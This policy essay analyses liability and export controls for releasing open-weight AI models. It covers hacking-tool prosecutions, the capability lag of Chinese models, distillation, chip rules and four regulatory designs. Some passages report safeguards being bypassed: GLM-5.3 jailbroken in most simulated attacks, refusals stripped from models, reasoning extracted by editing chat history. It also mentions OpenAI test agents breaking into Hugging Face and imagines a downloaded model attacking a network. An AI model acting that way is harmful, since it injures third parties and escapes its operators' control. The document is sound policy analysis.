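American prosecutors convicted the makers of hacking tools mainly on evidence of intent, such as where they advertised and how they helped customers who had revealed criminal plans. A laboratory that publishes a general model on an open website, with instructions for programmers, doesn't know who downloads it and earns nothing extra from a thief. It surely knows that a few of its users will be thieves, but after the Supreme Court's ruling on Mexico's suit against gun makers, that knowledge alone would probably not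 make it guilty of aiding and abetting. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people modified or used the model.

Suppose a man downloads the same model, trains it to comply with every request and sells access on a hacking forum for $100 a month. He advertises that it writes malware and convincing fraudulent emails. When a customer complains that a bank's staff are ignoring the emails, he offers advice. He is in much the same position as Grubbs, who sold LuminosityLink, and the model's many lawful uses would help him no more than the lawful uses of remote control helped Yücel. Nor could he easily argue that customers might have downloaded a similar model free, since a jury might infer that they paid him for something the free models lacked.

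In 2023 sellers advertised chatbots called WormGPT and FraudGPT to criminals. In December 2024 Microsoft brought a civil suit against a group it later named Storm-2139, accusing it of using stolen customer credentials to access Microsoft's hosted AI services and of selling others a way to make forbidden images. The theft gave Microsoft a straightforward complaint. A seller who runs downloaded weights on his own computers hasn't broken into anyone's system, so American prosecutors would probably have to charge him with conspiracy or with aiding and abetting his customers, as they did with Bondars.

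Removing a model's refusals is weak evidence of intent by itself. Wallace and colleagues note that people have published "uncensored" versions of many open models. Some have innocent purposes. The search company Perplexity released a version of a Chinese model that it had retrained to answer questions about subjects the Chinese government censors. A security team might want a model that doesn't refuse to examine malware. Like antivirus evasion in a testing tool, removing refusals looks suspicious mainly alongside the seller's other conduct.

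A British laboratory faces a greater legal risk under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, which covers data as well as programs. Its safety report might record the same belief that exposed the programmer in Leeds to liability, that somebody would probably misuse the product. The prosecutors' guidance would probably protect the laboratory, since a popular general model has many lawful users. But the law still gives laboratories a reason to test less carefully, because their findings could be used as evidence against them.

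Export law could instead give companies a reason to release model weights. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that when a hosted model gives a foreigner controlled technical information, the company running it is the exporter, even if the user tricked the model. The company decides who gets access and what safeguards to install. The essay leaves open-weight models aside, but its reasoning suggests that whoever runs a downloaded copy would be responsible for its answers. A company could then reduce its liability by giving up control, an incentive the Tornado Cash ruling also created.

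The publisher still seems to bear some responsibility. A laboratory has complete control over the weights until it releases them. If it finds in testing that a model can break into well-defended networks and publishes the weights anyway, the people who commit the break-ins deserve most of the blame. But the laboratory could foresee the break-ins when it chose to publish, even if no prosecutor could prove that it wanted them.

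The claim that responsibility lies with the user also depends on someone having chosen to do harm. Nobody at OpenAI told its test agents to break into Hugging Face, but OpenAI had both built and run them, so it was clearly responsible. Responsibility would be less clear if a small company downloaded a model, gave it an ordinary task and found that it had attacked a stranger's network, because the company would have neither built the model nor expected the attack.

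## Could controls on releasing weights work when other countries publish models?

The small company whose downloaded model attacked a stranger's network could have got that model from a Chinese developer as easily as from an American one. Critics of American controls stressed this point in 2026. R Street's *Model Panic* argued that developers in Jakarta, São Paulo or Nairobi would not wait for the US government to settle its policies. It said they would use whatever was available, which was increasingly Chinese, and would be wary of any technology that officials could turn off. After the June order against Fable 5, companies were already using that fear to sell their models. According to Lawfare, the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) concluded that governments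 should abandon export controls that fail to achieve their aims.

An essay in Just Security made a more careful version of the futility claim. It accepted that controls may slow a rival down, but argued that they can no longer decide who leads in AI because people on every continent release and adapt open models. This argument doesn't count against a control meant only to delay the spread of one dangerous ability, which was roughly the purpose of the encryption controls. The stronger claim that controls achieve nothing holds only if foreign models are about as good as the one withheld, foreign developers can build them without American help, and those developers keep publishing them.

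### How far behind are the open models?

Researchers usually measure the gap between open-weight and hosted models in months. They take an open-weight model's score and count the time between its release and that of the first hosted model to reach the same score. The programmer yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, did this in June with a general index of ability. GLM-5.2 scored 51, a score GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But by then the best hosted model, Fable 5, had reached 60, so people who downloaded GLM-5.2 had a clearly weaker model. When hosted models improve quickly, an open-weight model can be only a few months behind and still be much less capable than the best hosted one.

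Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several of these estimates. Across many kinds of task, open-weight models lagged hosted ones by about three months in October 2025, and Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months. On hacking tests alone, the lag was six to seven months in October 2026, when GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. That summer, AISI had estimated a lag of four to seven months. It had also warned that open-weight models might not repeat the jump that hosted models made in April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared. Epoch AI's higher estimate may partly reflect that jump, though the two groups used different tests.

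The lag seems shorter for building exploits, the ability that worries officials most. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, five months after Mythos Preview did. They used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but CAISI had just rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

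In November, the chairmen of two House committees wrote in a report that nobody could still assume Chinese models were safely six months behind in cybersecurity (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Anthropic's evidence supports this claim for exploits. Epoch AI's wider set of tests, published five weeks earlier, had put the lag at six months or slightly more.

### Kimi K3 and the talk of a ban

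Moonshot AI began offering Kimi K3 on its own servers on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. With 2.8 trillion weights, it was the largest open-weight model so far, according to *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026). At one byte per weight, the model fits on a portable drive, but loading it takes about 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few individuals own such a machine, so most users have to rent one or use a company that hosts the model.

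UK AISI and CAISI had published their test results four days before the weights came out. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and completed the simulated network attack in one attempt out of ten, compared with six and seven for the two best hosted models. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying either task. American officials therefore knew roughly what the model could do, but they had no power to stop a Beijing company from publishing it. They could only restrict what Americans did with it afterwards.

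Some of them were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. On the day K3's weights appeared, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Our position on open-weights models* that Anthropic had never advocated such a ban. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build models more powerful than America's and use them for permanent military superiority or for repression. In his view, that danger did not depend on whether American businesses used those models or whether anyone published the weights.

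A ban on use would also do little about crime. A thief abroad could still download K3, while law-abiding American companies would lose a cheap model. No American rule on using or releasing weights would have prevented the break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October. The House chairmen cite public reports that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China with a DeepSeek model.

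The ban makes more sense as protection against the models themselves. The chairmen worry that a Chinese model may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss, and that companies will come to depend on its developer. Law-abiding companies face those risks, so a ban that only they obey could still work. The encryption controls also had much of their effect through such companies.

### How many Americans use Chinese models?

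Nobody has a good count of how widely Chinese open-weight models are used in the United States. The chairmen found them "already widely used across the American economy" but said much of the use was hard to track. They looked closely at Airbnb, DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reported from their findings that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One of these, an assistant, handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

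That last detail helps explain why the statistics are poor. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), by an employee of the American open-weight developer Reflection, says that three providers account for about 88% of the AI that American companies rent through programming interfaces. But a company that runs Qwen on its own servers rents nothing from Alibaba, so it may not appear in the figures.

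Price is a large part of the attraction. AISI estimated that one full attempt at its network attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

The chairmen compared all this to the network equipment of the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress eventually set up a $5 billion programme to remove. The comparison is only partly right, because Beijing cannot switch off or alter weights that Airbnb has already downloaded, and Airbnb depends on Alibaba only if it wants the next version. The chairmen are more convincing when they say that models are harder to trace than radios, because developers adapt and rename models and build them into other products.

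### What Washington had done by December

The US government did much less than the reports in July had suggested. In mid-October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that it had neither banned the models nor put their developers on the Entity List over distillation. Z.ai was already on that list under another name, Zhipu, but was still able to publish GLM-5.3 because the list restricts only what others may supply to it.

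Members of Congress focused on the government's own purchases. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would keep models made by ten named developers, including Moonshot, out of the Defense Department. It would also cover models that others derive from these by retraining, merging or distillation. The part about distillation would be hard to enforce, because a distilled model need not share any weights with the one it learned from.

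In September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported on a third bill, which would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. In November the House chairmen also recommended building up American alternatives and keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) reported their warning that removing the models later would take years. A government may choose its own suppliers, so rules like these avoid most of the constitutional problems of requiring a licence to publish.

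### Will Chinese developers keep publishing?

The claim that controls are futile depends on other countries continuing to publish models, and in 2026 there were signs that China might restrict releases. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, Reuters reported in July that China's Commerce Ministry had met leading developers Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreigners' use of their best models. One option was to ban public release altogether. Moonshot published K3's weights that month, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3 soon afterwards. In August, Webster (2026) noted in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers had been predicting a crackdown since January 2025, "yet the open releases have kept coming".

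On 16 October the ministry went further and proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would apply when models containing restricted technology are deployed abroad, but not to access through a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. A CNAS commentary, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, describes a potential shift in Beijing's long support for open-weight models.

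The Chinese draft is almost the reverse of American policy. In June the Commerce Department treated the use of a hosted model as an export, while American law generally does not restrict published weights. The Chinese rule would restrict transfers of the model itself, which a government cannot reverse, but not hosted access. It is less clear whether posting weights on a public website would count as deploying them abroad. If it did, a Chinese laboratory might need permission to publish them.

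Companies also have commercial reasons to close their models. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* reports that some Chinese laboratories had begun keeping their newest weights private by April, and it expects a mixture of open and closed releases. The Jamestown Foundation also expects different tiers of model to be treated differently. Some of the new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, according to the House chairmen. Foreign laboratories may well release fewer of their most capable models, the ones for which controls matter most. Older weights would remain available to everyone, whatever Beijing decided.

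### Copying a model through its answers

Programmers outside the United States could write encryption software without American products. Chinese AI developers appear to depend more on American models through distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger model's answers. Answers that include the stronger model's step-by-step reasoning are especially useful because the new model can imitate the method as well as the result. According to the House chairmen, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models.

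The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation may explain why K3 did so badly at exploits. This is plausible because American companies' filters block many requests for exploits, which leaves fewer such answers to copy. It is still a guess about how Moonshot trained the model.

Zhou reports that Anthropic announced a set of defences in October. It stopped users from editing the history of a conversation, which people had done to extract reasoning, and built a two-stage system for detecting bulk copying. It also cut the quotas of suspicious accounts and banned tens of thousands of them. Anthropic said these steps reduced the reasoning that outsiders could extract by 90% to 99%, but also lost it some sales and disrupted legitimate users. It wanted other American companies to do the same, because copiers would otherwise move to whichever service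 was least protected.

If distillation explains much of China's progress, American companies can lengthen China's lag by blocking it, and the foreign supply of models is less independent than the futility claim requires. But nobody has shown how long the lag would be without distillation. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) emphasises another cause of progress, the more efficient algorithms and designs that developers everywhere are finding. Those improvements would continue even if American companies blocked all distillation.

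Publishing an American frontier model's weights would also give away more than distillation does. Someone with the weights can start from the model itself, without using fraudulent accounts to collect its outputs.

### Where controls can still bite

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. He argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, stages that a government can reach because few suppliers can perform them. Encryption had hardly any such stages. Bernstein's cipher filled fewer than four pages and would run on an ordinary computer, whereas a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes 25,000 advanced chips about four months.

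Few countries can make those chips or the machines that produce them. American Action Forum reports that the United States, Europe and Japan account for 89% of the value added in chipmaking equipment. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that China still cannot make frontier AI chips in the quantity or quality it needs, and that its developers therefore depend on foreign cloud computing.

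The chip controls have not stopped Chinese laboratories from building strong models, as Chatham House points out, citing DeepSeek. The controls may even encourage laboratories to publish their weights. An expert named Chan told Scientific American that scarce computing power makes open weights more attractive to a company like Moonshot, because its model can spread even if the company lacks the hardware to serve every user. Restricting chips to slow Chinese developers might therefore make their models somewhat weaker but more widely available.

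Chinese laboratories could avoid the chip controls by renting chips in third countries. In November 2026, BIS issued a rule to close this gap, saying that it aligned controls on remote access with those on physical shipments (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

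The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure based on a chip's peak speed. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rates about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

It would take 760 such chips about ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. So the rule covers much smaller jobs than training a frontier model from scratch, including retraining one or serving it to customers. BIS also adds up the chips in data centres that work as one. A Chinese laboratory that rented 500 H100s at each of two linked sites would be under the threshold at each site but over it in total.

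The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works. The word "knowledge" is an obvious weakness, because a customer can rent through a company that hides its ownership. But the rule applies to businesses with buildings, contracts and electricity bills, which are much easier to inspect than a person with a file.

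The companies that host models may be another point of control. Firms that provide access to models are often in the best position to act against misuse, according to Truth on the Market, which favors dropping ineffective export controls. Relying on hosts works better for K3, which needs about 35 chips, than for GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so at one byte each it would need only about four of the same chips. A criminal group could buy those and run the model without a host.

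All of these controls also depend on developers keeping unpublished weights secret. A thief who copied a frontier model would quickly gain the capability that chip controls are meant to delay, and would not need 25,000 chips to run it.

### What a few months can buy

A delay is valuable only if somebody uses it. Fasano and colleagues write that the organisations in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before a comparable open-weight model appeared. That is a lot for five months, although some of the flaws may still need repair.

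Epoch AI's October experiment on the Firefox browser shows how the benefit can be lost. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before the repaired browser reaches users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits needed only one click from the victim. Defenders had already found and fixed the flaws, but anyone with the model could still attack users who were waiting for the update.

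The months of delay therefore help least the organisations that install updates late. Papadatos, quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, thinks the industry should not publish dangerous abilities at all, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. Delaying publication only postpones the problem for slow organisations, unless someone uses the time to fix their systems.

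### One release under four designs

Suppose that on 27 July 2026, when Moonshot published K3, a company in Seattle was about to publish a model as good at hacking as the best hosted American models. The company had trained it using 3 × 10²⁶ operations. In tests, the model completed the simulated network attack in seven attempts out of ten and ran its own code on the target in 20 of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. K3 had completed the attack in one attempt out of ten and had not run its own code on the target in any of the 41 tasks.

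Stopping this release would have gained between one month and about five. GLM-5.3's weights came out about a month later, and by Z.ai's account only two models did better on ExploitBench. If GLM-5.3 was close enough in capability, the benefit would have ended after that month. If Epoch AI's lag of six to seven months is a better guide, an open-weight model equal to June's best hosted models would appear around the turn of the year.

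| Design | Earlier regime it resembles | Objection it meets | Objection it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Key-length limits on encryption | The definition is too vague to follow | Size is a poor guide to danger |
| Capability test before publication | Government review of encryption products before export | The rule catches harmless software | A licence to publish is a prior restraint |
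| End-use and end-user controls | The Entity List and the 2021 rule on hacking tools | Good and bad users run the same code | Nobody can vet the people who download a public file |
| Advance notice | Emails to the government about published encryption code | Officials can suppress a publication they dislike | Notice cannot stop a dangerous release |

A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have covered the Seattle model, and the company could have predicted this before it began training. It might then have trained a smaller model on the large model's answers, using 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and published that instead, unless the rule also counted the computation used to train the large one. Better algorithms would weaken the threshold further each year, because developers could build more capable models with the same amount of computation. Officials could tie the threshold to the largest model already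 published, as BIS once planned, but they would then have to find out how much computation Moonshot had used for K3.

The result of a capability test depends almost entirely on which tasks the testers choose. On the network attack, a criminal would need about ten attempts on average with K3 and between one and two with the Seattle model. At $46 an attempt, the better model would save him roughly $400, which is little reason to forbid publication. On ExploitBench, the Seattle model succeeded at 20 tasks that K3 could not do, which is a much stronger reason. An agency that compares each release with what people can already download should use tests that, like ExploitBench, include tasks the available models cannot do.

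A refusal could lapse as soon as somebody abroad published an equal model, since blocking the release would then be futile. Seattle's refusal might have ended in September if testers had judged GLM-5.3 equivalent. The procedural safeguards from *Freedman* would limit the risk that officials abuse the power. *Responsibility follows control* accepts that irreversibility is the best argument for blocking a release, but would allow blocking one only on extraordinary evidence, and only where safeguards in products and rules on their use could not prevent a serious danger in time. That seems a sensible standard for something so close to censorship, though it will sometimes let a dangerous model through.

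End-user controls would require the Seattle company to know its users. It could register them, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for their models that are best at exploits, but then it would no longer be publishing the weights. According to Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*, checks on customers would destroy open access. The policy centre NSPC Batten (2025) considers it nearly impossible to show that anyone knew how people would use published weights. If the company gave the weights only to 200 vetted hospitals and security firms, one careless recipient could put them on the internet permanently. End-user controls suit chips and rented computing power, where the supplier keeps dealing with the customer.

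Under an advance-notice rule, the company could publish on a date it chose if it told the government, say, 60 days before and gave selected defenders the model in the meantime. Officials could not refuse, so the rule raises fewer constitutional problems than a licence, although a compulsory wait still delays speech. Sixty days would give defenders time to find and repair many flaws, and it should also cover the time users need to install the repairs.

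If testing during those 60 days showed that the model could shut down a power grid, notice alone would not let anyone stop the release. Congress would need to add an emergency power to block it, with the capability test as evidence and quick review by a judge. Requiring notice for most frontier models and refusing release for a very few looks better than any of the four designs alone, though it would not bind Moonshot or Z.ai.
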